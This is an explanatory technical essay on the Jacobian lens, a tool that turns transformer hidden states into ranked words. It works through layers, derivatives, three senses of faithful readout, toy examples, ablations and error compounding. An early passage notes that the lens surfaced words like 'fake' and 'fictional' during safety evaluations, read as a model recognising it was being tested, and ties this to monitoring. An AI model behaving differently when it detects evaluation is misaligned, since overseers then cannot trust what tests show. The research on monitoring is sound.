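# Can a linear approximation of a transformer's remaining layers faithfully report its internal state in late layers?

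## Hidden states, derivatives and what counts as a faithful report

A transformer language model predicts the next word of a text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. People can't tell what these numbers mean just by looking at them, so interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have built tools called lenses. A lens converts the numbers at one point in the stack into a ranked list of words.

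*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which replaces all the layers after a chosen point with one matrix of derivatives. During safety evaluations of Claude models, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers take as signs that the model had recognised a test. Anyone monitoring a model this way needs to know when such words faithfully report its internal state. That depends on the layer at which the lens is applied and on what counts as faithful.

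### A transformer as repeated addition

The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. This vector is the *hidden state* at that position (much of the literature calls it the residual stream). In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the hidden state has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers change it one after another. Each layer computes an update and adds it on:

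$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is the update that the next layer computes. (The notation hides the fact that this update also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions.) Applying the equation again and again up to the last layer gives

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} f_k(h_k).$$

Nothing in this sum overwrites anything. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer adds its opposite.

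Each update has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Attention moves information between positions by comparing the current position with each earlier one, turning the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and taking a weighted sum of information from those positions. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to restore the original length.

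Attention and the MLP each take as input a normalised copy of the hidden state, meaning one rescaled to a standard size. The model normalises the state again after the last layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the common form as $N(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $z$ and $\Gamma$ is a fixed gain for each coordinate. The model then multiplies the normalised final state by the *unembedding*, a fixed matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

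A single matrix multiplication converts the final state into words, and the earliest state is close to the input token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the states in the middle as "computational, but not directly verbal".

If every step were linear, one matrix (plus a constant) could replace all the remaining layers exactly. Attention is nonlinear because its weights depend on the hidden states, so the update is a product of two terms that both change with the state. The MLP is nonlinear because of its curved function and, in the gated versions used by many current models, such as Llama 3, also because it multiplies two projections of the same vector together. Normalisation is nonlinear because the divisor $r(z)$ depends on $z$, so doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. The last normalisation, unlike those inside the layers, is fairly harmless for a ranked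 list of words, because it divides every token's score by the same positive number, which changes the probabilities but not the order.

### Derivatives and first-order approximation

A derivative gives a linear approximation of a curved function near one point. For example, a "layer" that acts on a single number could be $g(x) = x + x^2/10$, where $x$ is the old state passing through unchanged and $x^2/10$ is the update. At $x = 2$, the output is 2.4 and the slope is $1 + 2x/10 = 1.4$. If the input rises by 0.1, the predicted rise in the output is 0.14 and the true rise is 0.141. If the input rises by 3, the predicted rise is 4.2 and the true rise is 5.1. This first-order approximation is accurate for small changes, and its error grows with the size of the step and the curvature of the function.

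The slope describes *changes* in the output, so multiplying the whole input by the slope need not give the output. Here it gives $1.4 \times 2 = 2.8$, but the output is 2.4. A tool that multiplies an entire hidden state by derivatives does the same thing, so we need a further argument or a measurement to show that the product resembles the true final state.

For a function from one vector to another, the slope becomes a matrix called the *Jacobian*. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes as input coordinate $j$ changes. For hidden states of 1,600 numbers, it has 2.56 million entries. The Jacobian of one layer is $I + \partial f_\ell / \partial h_\ell$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the old state passing through, as the 1 did in the slope of 1.4. If we stack the hidden states of all positions into one long vector, then by the chain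 rule the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the end is the product of the remaining layers' Jacobians. This product has few factors near the last layer and none at the final state, where the Jacobian is exactly the identity.

### What a lens does

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's hidden state, as if the remaining layers added nothing to it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) replaced that assumption with a matrix and constant vector for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's output distribution.

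It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work. Nostalgebraist points out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer. The middle states would keep all their information, but the unembedding would turn them into gibberish. Real transformers tend not to do this, because a layer of the form $x + f(x)$ keeps the same coordinates by default. The coordinates still drift, so there is less reason to expect the final unembedding to fit states further from the output. The Jacobian lens corrects for this drift with derivatives averaged over many contexts.

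*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, gives an example using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first across layers 22 to 24, then showed "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is an *intermediate concept* here, something the model works out on the way to an answer but doesn't write. This is a single prompt chosen as a demonstration, so it shows what a readout looks like but not how often readouts are right.

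### Three senses of "faithful"

A readout is *numerically faithful* if its linear map approximates the remaining layers well enough that the mapped state is close to the true final state, or at least yields similar probabilities. Belrose and colleagues measured one aspect of this for the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. They averaged the lens's token probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages of the model's real output. For most layers, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens did far better, as expected, because it is trained to match the output distribution.

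A readout is *causally faithful* if changing a hidden-state direction it relies on heavily also changes the model's output, and does so in the way the readout predicts. Belrose and colleagues call the second requirement "stimulus-response alignment": a manipulation that doubles the probability of "dog" in the readout should have a similar effect on the model's output. Two manipulations are common in this literature. An *ablation* subtracts the state's component along a chosen direction $w$, leaving $h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$. A *swap* exchanges the state's components along two directions, such as those for "France" and "China", and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) classes lenses as observational decoders that cannot establish a causal mechanism by themselves. The Jacobian lens comes closer than its predecessors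 because a derivative describes the effect of a change. But its derivatives describe very small changes and are averaged over other texts, so its predictions still have to be tested by changing the state in a particular text and observing the output.

A report has *content faithfulness* if its top words name what the state holds. Testing this requires some independent knowledge of the content. Researchers can get it from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the hidden state. A probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to what the state holds, so a careful study also trains one on randomly assigned labels and counts only the difference between the two accuracies. Researchers can also tell the model what to think about. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting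 hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers.

That result also shows that numerical and content faithfulness can conflict, so a readout that gets the output wrong is sometimes better at revealing intermediate concepts. The model's actual next token was "edly", the rest of the word. A numerically perfect readout would have given "edly" at every layer and shown nothing about fruit. Gurnee and colleagues similarly complain that the tuned lens's readouts tend to jump to the answer and miss the intermediate concepts.

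### Present and used

Suppose a prompt describes France without naming it, and a model must name the capital. The model has to infer "France" and from that "Paris". We can see what happens to "France" afterwards in a toy model whose hidden state is two numbers, $(c, p)$. The number $c$ records the country (1 for France, −1 for China), and $p$ records the capital (1 for Paris, −1 for Beijing). At first, $p$ is 0. One layer looks up the capital by adding $c$ to $p$. The other layers add nothing, and the unembedding scores tokens from $p$ alone.

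The state is $(1, 0)$ before the lookup and $(1, 1)$ after it, and the model answers "Paris". Changing $c$ to −1 before the lookup makes the state after it $(-1, -1)$, and the model answers "Beijing". Making the same change one layer later, after the lookup, gives $(-1, 1)$, and the model still answers "Paris". The derivative of the final $p$ with respect to $c$ drops from 1 before the lookup to 0 after it, although the lookup does not change $c$.

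After the lookup, a probe on $c$ recovers France every time, but changing that information has no effect on the answer. The linear map for the remaining layers is the identity, which is exact, and its readout is "Paris". This readout is numerically perfect, and it is causally right because it gives $c$ no weight and $c$ no longer has any influence. It still fails on content, even with no approximation error, because it omits France, which the state still holds.

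Real models are more complicated than two numbers. "France" may still matter for later words, and its direction may overlap with the unembedding row for the token "France". But experiments also show that information can be present in a model without being used for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a language that the text never named, and set four kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts for a Spanish passage at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state across the tokens of the question. The model now named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

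The model still used the passage's language to write the continuation, through some other part of the hidden state that the swap left unchanged. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that an unchanged answer in an ablation experiment does not prove that information went unused, because a redundant copy or another pathway may have carried it. The Spanish experiment shows that the word's appearance in a readout, even one built from derivatives, does not settle whether that copy of the information matters to the task.

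The readout can also omit information the model is using. When the same model continued text that wrapped at a fixed column, it broke lines at about the right width, which requires some running count of characters. But no number words appeared in the readout until the model was asked for the count.

### The puzzle near the output

Based on the arithmetic alone, a linear readout should improve steadily in later layers, because fewer nonlinear layers remain, the product of Jacobians has fewer factors, and the sum of missing updates has fewer terms. Gurnee and colleagues find that the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity in the last layers, and that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely there.

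This expectation is not guaranteed to hold, because a single late layer can make a large change. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from the preceding sentence, and the prediction emerged only in the very last layers. Still, the linear map is exact by construction at the final state, and there is little left to approximate in the layers just below it.

Yet the intermediate concepts largely disappear from the readouts in those same layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such concepts appear between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth (the *workspace layers*). Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise. In the last few layers, above that band (the *output layers*), the readout shows little besides the next token, as in the citrus example, where "edly" replaces "orange".

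Approximation error is a poor explanation for this, since it should shrink in later layers. The two-number model suggests that a readout can predict the output a state leads to exactly and still omit much of what the state contains. The readout alone can't show whether a real network's late hidden state still contains the intermediate concepts or has lost them.

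## How the Jacobian lens turns a hidden state into words

The Jacobian lens multiplies a layer's hidden state by a matrix specific to that layer, then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding. A concept can be missing from the readout because the hidden state no longer holds it, or because the lens gives it no weight.

### Averaged Jacobians for single relations

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models complete simple facts, such as "Miles Davis plays the" followed by "trumpet". They took the hidden state $s$ at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and the final hidden state $o$ from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything the model does in between is a nonlinear function, $o = F(s)$. Near one particular subject $s_0$, the first-order approximation is

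$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - W s_0,$$

where $W$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $s_0$. The researchers computed $W$ and $b$ for eight musicians, averaged each, and applied the resulting map to musicians outside the eight. They did the same for 46 other relations.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the map's top word matched the model's own for over 60% of subjects in almost half of the relations. The map did badly on others, such as companies and their CEOs. The test included only facts that the model completed correctly, so in these cases the linear map failed to recover answers that the model could produce. Hernandez and colleagues also found that $W$ underestimates the size of changes, so they multiplied $W$ by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1. They then applied such maps at every layer to make an "attribute lens", which shows, for example, which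 instrument a hidden state implies even when no instrument appears in the model's output.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Xia and Kalita, tested the approximation without the constant vector $b$, multiplying the subject's state by the averaged Jacobian alone. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the approximation's top word matched GPT-J's 90% of the time, compared with 95% when the constant was included. On other kinds of relation, it matched 40% of the time without the constant and 61% with it.

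The Jacobian lens has no constant either, so these results are a reason to doubt its numerical faithfulness. But a constant adds the same thing to every readout, whatever the hidden state contains. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens almost entirely because of its constant. Leaving the constant out therefore makes sense if the aim is to learn what a particular state contains.

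### From one relation to the whole network

The Jacobian lens applies the same approximation without restricting it to one relation. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues define

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fraction is the Jacobian of the final state at position $t'$ with respect to the layer-$\ell$ state at position $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and prompts. The result is one square matrix per layer, with as many rows as the hidden state has entries.

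The lens includes later positions because a model often stores information well before using it. This lets the lens detect a concept that is likely to appear in the model's output several words later. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate the model's general tendency to bring up a concept from how the concept is used in one particular text.

To read a hidden state, the lens computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

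where $W_U$ is the unembedding. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this formula is exactly the logit lens.

One could also fit a matrix by regression to predict final states from middle ones. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, argues against this. When a middle state contains "basketball", the final state tends to contain other things that later layers have computed from it, and the fitted matrix would map "basketball" to those too. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal increase in "basketball", which the review argues is too small to trigger that computation.

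This argument is partly right. A derivative leaves out computations that only a large change would trigger, but it includes any that respond to small changes. In the two-number model of France and Paris, a tiny increase in "France" before the lookup produces an equal increase in "Paris", so a readout based on the derivative at that point would be "Paris", even though the state so far holds only "France".

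### Computing the matrix

Neural network software computes derivatives by backpropagation. One backward pass starts from a single output number and gives its derivative with respect to every hidden state in the network. The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published uses this as follows:

1. Run a prompt through the model and store the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate $i$ of the final hidden state and sum its values over all positions. Run one backward pass from this sum.
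3. At each layer, average the resulting derivatives over source positions. This gives row $i$ of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every coordinate, then average the matrices over all prompts.

The sum in step 2 covers all positions, but targets before the source contribute nothing because information in these models never flows backwards through the text. Each backward pass goes through the whole stack, so it supplies one row of every layer's matrix. The largest GPT-2 would need 1,600 passes per prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took derivatives of the state one layer before the end. Once the matrices are computed, the lens needs only one additional matrix multiplication per hidden state.

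*JLence*, an independent reimplementation for small Qwen and Gemma models, reports two checks of its code. In the first, setting the matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly. The second changed hidden states slightly, ran the network again, and compared the change in the final state with the change the computed Jacobian predicted. The two agreed to within about 2%. *J-Lens*, an account of a failed replication on GPT-2, reports the same two checks, with an error below one part in a million in the second. An arithmetic mistake in the derivatives is therefore an unlikely explanation for that failure. The checks show that the code computes the derivatives correctly, but they don't test whether an average of those derivatives describes any particular text well.

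### Why overall scale drops out

The formula and the pseudocode seem inconsistent, because the formula averages over target positions and the pseudocode sums over them. A prompt of $S$ tokens has $S(S+1)/2$ pairs of a source position and a target position at or after it. Averaging over all pairs divides the total by this number, while the pseudocode divides it by $S$. For prompts of equal length, the two matrices differ by a factor of $(S+1)/2$, which is 64.5 for 128 tokens. *JLence* averages over pairs, and its matrix at the final state is $2/(S+1)$ times the identity, as this arithmetic implies.

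The factor does not change the readout, because the final normalisation cancels any overall scaling of the vector. The Jacobian lens therefore does not need the constant $\beta$ that Hernandez and colleagues introduced. In their map, $\beta$ changes the balance between $Ws$ and $b$, but the Jacobian lens has no $b$, so $\beta$ would cancel.

Normalisation also discards the size of the mapped vector. If a hidden state has only a faint component along every direction the lens uses, normalisation enlarges the mapped vector to the standard size, and the softmax still produces a confident-looking list of words. The top words show which concepts are strongest relative to the others, but not how strong they are.

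The Jacobian lens averages derivatives of hidden states and then normalises the particular state that it maps. The normalisation has to come after the averaging. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging the derivatives of the token scores would be a different operation, because the derivative of the normalisation depends on the context.

### A readout by hand

Suppose that hidden states have two entries, the vocabulary consists of "spider", "ant" and "the", and the normalisation's gain is 1 for both entries. At some middle layer, the hidden state and the averaged Jacobian are

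$$h = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ -2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix}7\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The root mean square of $(7, 1)$ is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so the normalised vector is $(1.4, 0.2)$. If the unembedding row for "spider" is $(1, 0)$, its score is 1.4. The row for "ant" is $(1, -1)$, which gives 1.2, and the row for "the" is $(0, 1)$, which gives 0.2. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 47%, 39% and 14%.

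The logit lens skips $J$ and normalises $h$ itself, which gives about $(0.45, 1.34)$. With the same unembedding rows, "the" now comes first.

| Token | Unembedding row | Row of $W_U J$ | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 27% | 47% |
| ant | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 7% | 39% |
| the | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 66% | 14% |

Both lenses use the same state and unembedding. They give different results because this layer writes "spider" mostly in the second coordinate, while the unembedding reads it from the first, and only the Jacobian lens corrects for that.

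### J-lens vectors

We can also calculate the score from the rows of $W_U J$, shown in the middle column of the table. The row for "spider" is $(1, 2)$, and its inner product with $h$ is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 7$. Dividing by 5 gives 1.4 again. Gurnee and colleagues call each row of $W_U J_\ell$ a *J-lens vector*, the direction in the layer's hidden state that raises the score of one token. A real model also applies the gain $\Gamma$. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* includes it explicitly, so the direction for token $w$ is $J_\ell^\top \Gamma^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is that token's unembedding row written as a column.

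To test for one concept without ranking the whole vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues take the inner product of the state with a single J-lens vector, or the cosine of the angle between them, and check whether the result exceeds a threshold.

As *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) notes, the directions for different tokens may overlap, so one concept can fill a readout with near-synonyms. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also use a *sparse decomposition*. They approximate the hidden state as

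$$h_\ell \approx \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors and usually no more than 25 of the coefficients $a_i$ differ from zero. To find the coefficients they use gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that adds one vector at a time and adjusts the coefficients as it goes.

In the example, the best single vector is the one for "spider", with a coefficient of 1.4. Subtracting it from the state leaves $(-0.4, 0.2)$, which is exactly 0.2 times the vector for "the". "Ant" gets a coefficient of zero despite its 39% in the readout, because its high score came from its overlap with "spider". This decomposition isn't unique, since the same state also equals 1.4 times the vector for "ant" plus 1.6 times the vector for "the". Real models have far more tokens than hidden-state entries, so a state has many such decompositions, and the list of active concepts depends partly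 on the algorithm used to select one.

The limit of 25 comes from a test in which Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors one by one and compared how much each improved the approximation with how much random directions did. In the workspace layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors stopped doing better than random directions after about 25 in the median case. Those vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance in the hidden states than the same number of random directions did. Most of the variance in a hidden state therefore lies outside this short list of words.

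### Ablations and swaps

Ablating the "spider" vector in the example leaves $(-0.4, 0.2)$, whose inner product with the "spider" vector is 0. As a side effect, the inner product with the "ant" vector falls from 6 to −1. In broader ablations, Gurnee and colleagues remove the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors at each position. They keep the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation disturbs the model's reasoning and not just its choice of next token.

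For a swap, they put the source and target vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ and compute the state's coordinates along them, $c = V^\dagger h$. Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which takes the overlap between the two vectors into account. The new state is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Multiplying out the formula shows more directly what a swap adds:

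$$V(\sigma(c) - c) = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

In the example, the coordinates are 1.6 for "spider" and −0.2 for "ant". They differ by 1.8, so the swap adds $1.8 \times (2, -1)$ and the state becomes $(4.6, 1.2)$. The inner product with "ant" rises from 6 to 15, while the one with "spider" stays at 7 because the two vectors overlap, so "ant" now ranks first. Gurnee and colleagues made the corresponding swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

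The expanded formula also shows that a swap does little when the source is barely present, since $c_s - c_t$ is then small. This matches the results of Gurnee and colleagues, who tested 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words. The answer that fits the new concept ranked first in 76 cases, and failures were concentrated where the source concept had been weak. Doubling the size of the change raised the count to 101. A swap can therefore fail even when the model was using the concept, because the change may have been too small or the model may keep the concept in some other direction.

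Making the change larger causes its own problems. According to the review that Anthropic invited, averaged Jacobians probably give noisy directions, so an ablation removes only part of a concept, and a larger change made to compensate also adds more of the error. While building Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a public interface with ready-made lenses for 36 open models, its developers noticed that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and that swapping at fewer layers worked better.

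### Variations on the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored each version on how often known intermediate concepts appeared near the top of its readouts, and on how much the model's output changed when they ablated the corresponding directions.

A small change to a hidden state alters both the information that attention moves and the attention weights, which determine where that information comes from. The standard recipe differentiates through both. A "frozen" version treats the attention weights as constants, so the Jacobian covers only changes in the information moved. The frozen version sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output, but otherwise the two performed similarly.

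*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) freezes normalisation and the nonlinear part of the MLP, as well as the attention weights, for one particular input. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output for that input almost exactly. The one-number layer $g(x) = x + x^2/10$ shows why. At $x = 2$, treating one of the two factors in $x^2$ as a constant turns the function into $x + 0.2x = 1.2x$. Multiplying 2 by 1.2 gives the true output of 2.4, whereas multiplying it by the ordinary slope of 1.4 gives 2.8. But 1.2 is the wrong slope for predicting changes. If the input rises by 0.1, it predicts a rise of 0.12 in the output, while the true rise is 0.141. Freezing can therefore reproduce the output at one input more accurately while making predictions about interventions worse. The Jacobian lens with frozen attention does not reproduce the output exactly, because it freezes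 only the attention weights and then averages over other texts.

A second choice is how to average the Jacobians. Those from some positions and prompts are far larger than the rest and can dominate a mean, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried the median of each matrix entry. The results were similar, but the mean was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts. Leaving out the first few tokens of each prompt, or positions where the next token was punctuation or a space, didn't meaningfully improve the results either.

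The readouts therefore aren't sensitive to which of these options is used. This is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because every version replaces the remaining layers with a single averaged matrix and would share any error this introduces.

The Jacobian lens is a matrix with millions of entries, but 10 prompts were enough for it to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on these tests. Using 1,000 prompts improved the results modestly. According to the notes to *jacobian-lens*, the code that Anthropic released with the paper, about 100 prompts give a usable lens.

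## Errors from replacing many nonlinear layers with one linear map

The Jacobian lens uses a matrix averaged over many texts. Computing the Jacobian for a single text, at the hidden state we want to read, removes the error from averaging, but multiplying the state by this matrix still doesn't give the true final state.

### The dropped constant

Let $F$ be the function that all the remaining layers compute together, with the hidden states at other positions fixed. Near a state $h_0$, a Taylor expansion gives

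$$F(h) = F(h_0) + J(h - h_0) + R(h),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian at $h_0$ and the remainder $R(h)$ is whatever the linear rule gets wrong. For a smooth function, the remainder shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step, so halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter or less.

At $h = h_0$ the expansion is exact, but only because the step is zero and the answer is the constant $F(h_0)$, which we get by running the network. The lens leaves this constant out and computes $J h_0$. To see what that product approximates, we can set $h = 0$ in the expansion and rearrange:

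$$J h_0 = F(h_0) - F(0) + R(0).$$

The product is therefore a first-order estimate of how much the final state would change if we removed the hidden state entirely. Removing it is a step as long as the state itself, and the linear rule is reliable only for short steps. For the one-number layer $x + x^2/10$ at $x = 2$, the product is 2.8 and the true output is 2.4. Because $F(0)$ is 0, the whole gap of 0.4 is the remainder.

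### One update before the output

Normalisation makes the dropped constant matter even at the very end of the network. Rescaling the hidden state doesn't change the normalised copy that attention and the MLP receive, so it doesn't change the update $f$ that either of them computes. (Real models add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so this is very slightly inexact.) For any positive number $c$,

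$$f(ch) = f(h).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and then setting $c = 1$ gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\, h = 0.$$

This is a special case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The new state is $h + f(h)$, so its Jacobian is $I + \partial f/\partial h$, and

$$\left(I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right) h = h.$$

When only one update remains, the Jacobian correctly describes the effect of small changes to the state, but multiplying the state by the Jacobian returns the state unchanged. The product therefore omits the whole update, and the readout is the same as the logit lens's.

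The two-number model of France and Paris shows this if we add normalisation to it. The state before the lookup is $(1, 0)$, with a root mean square of 0.71, so the normalised copy is $(1.41, 0)$. The lookup adds the normalised $c$ to $p$, the state becomes $(1, 1.41)$, and the model answers "Paris". But slightly increasing $c$ doesn't change the normalised $c$, because "France" is the only thing in the state, and slightly changing $p$ has no first-order effect on it. The Jacobian is therefore the identity, and multiplying $(1, 0)$ by it gives $(1, 0)$, which doesn't include "Paris". Without normalisation, the same calculation gave $(1, 1)$, which was correct.

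If the state also contains other things, increasing $c$ raises the normalised $c$, but increasing the other things lowers it. These effects cancel exactly in the product $Jh$.

A full transformer layer makes two updates, one from attention and one from the MLP. In models such as GPT-J, both are computed from the same normalised state, so the result holds for the whole layer. In the more common design, the MLP works on the state after attention has added its update $a$. If $M$ is the Jacobian of the MLP's update, Euler's theorem gives $M(h + a) = 0$, so $Mh = -Ma$, and the whole layer's Jacobian times $h$ is $h - Ma$. The term $-Ma$ is a correction for the MLP's sensitivity to $a$, but the product contains neither update itself. With more layers left, such corrections accumulate, and $Jh$ need not be close to $h$.

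The size of the omission depends on how much the last layer changes the state. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the unembedding directly to the state one layer before the end of the model Ouro-2.6B, and the top word matched the model's own for 71% of tokens. A readout that returns $h$ with one layer left would therefore get the top word wrong for the other 29%.

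Gurnee and colleagues deliberately leave the last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of their derivatives because including it sometimes added noise to the readouts. They suggest that this layer mostly calibrates the next-token prediction and contains less meaning.

The cancellation is exact only when the Jacobian and the state come from the same text. The Jacobian lens applies Jacobians from other texts, so the product can include part of an update that the same-text Jacobian would omit.

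### Exact reconstruction of one output

The missing update reappears if we treat the divisor as a constant. In the example above, the divisor is 0.71, so the lookup adds $c/0.71 = 1.41c$ to $p$. The resulting matrix maps $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1.41)$, which is the correct output.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), a revised version of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes every operation in the network as $A(x) \cdot x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ contains the nonlinear factors, such as the normalization divisor and the attention weights. Golden fixes every $A(x)$ at its value for one text and then computes the Jacobian. This "detached" Jacobian consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final state.

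Golden reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$ for this reconstruction in double precision, where relative error is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output. The earlier version of the paper gives errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision. Rounding alone would produce errors that shrink in this way as precision increases. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the ordinary Jacobians of the same models did not reproduce the output.

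As the one-number layer showed, such a matrix can still predict the effects of changes badly. Many matrices map one given state to one given output. For example, the matrix

$$A = \frac{F(h_0)\, h_0^\top}{\lVert h_0 \rVert^2}$$

reproduces the output perfectly for any network at all, since $A h_0 = F(h_0)$. It also implies that changes perpendicular to $h_0$ never have any effect, which is absurd. Golden's matrices contain far more information than this one because they come from the network's own weights, and Golden has used them to insert concepts into unrelated text.

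In the two-number model, the frozen divisor gives a wrong prediction for one change, and the ordinary Jacobian gives a wrong prediction for another. The table shows the value of $p$ after the lookup when we change $c$ before the lookup.

| Change to $c$ | True $p$ | Frozen divisor | Ordinary Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 (twice as much "France") | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 1 to −1 ("France" to "China") | −1.41 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

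For the ordinary Jacobian, the table's values are the true output at $c = 1$ plus the predicted change. This gives the right answer when we double "France", but the wrong answer when we replace it with "China", because the swap passes through a region where the slope is very different. The frozen matrix gives the right answer for the swap because the swap leaves the size of the state, and so the divisor, unchanged. It gives the wrong answer for the doubling.

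In the first version of the paper, Golden acknowledges that the reconstruction holds only at the input itself, not for nearby inputs. The matrices also have to be recomputed for every new text. Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens as giving up exact reconstruction in return for one map that works across texts. In a comment on the lens, Golden distinguishes interpreting a network's internal variables from explaining how the network computes them, and expects the lens to help mainly with interpreting them.

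### How errors compound over several layers

The dropped constant concerns the use of a Jacobian to read a state. A Jacobian can also be wrong about the effect of changing a state, and this error can grow with every layer. Consider a layer that acts on a single number:

$$f(x) = x + \max(0, x - 1).$$

The layer returns its input unchanged if the input is below 1, and otherwise adds the amount by which the input exceeds 1. At $x = 0.5$, any stack of these layers has slope 1, so if we raise the input by 1, to 1.5, the linear approximation predicts an output of 1.5 at every depth.

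| Number of layers | Linear forecast | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Each layer adds a new error of 0.5, because the forecast treats an input of 1.5 as if it were below the threshold. It also doubles the error from earlier layers, since the true slope above 1 is 2. If we had raised the input by only 0.4, to 0.9, the forecast would have been exact at any depth. A check with tiny changes, like those used to test the code in reimplementations of the lens, would therefore not reveal these errors.

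The error from dropping the constant also compounds. At $x = 1.5$ the Jacobian is 2, so multiplying the state by it at each layer gives 3, 6 and 12 after one, two and three layers. The true outputs are again 2, 3 and 5. Here the Jacobian gives the exact effect of small changes, but the product is more than twice the true output after three layers.

An early error can also shrink or vanish before the output if later layers reduce the difference between the true state and the forecast. In real networks, errors seem to grow in some cases and shrink in others, depending on where they start and how far they go.

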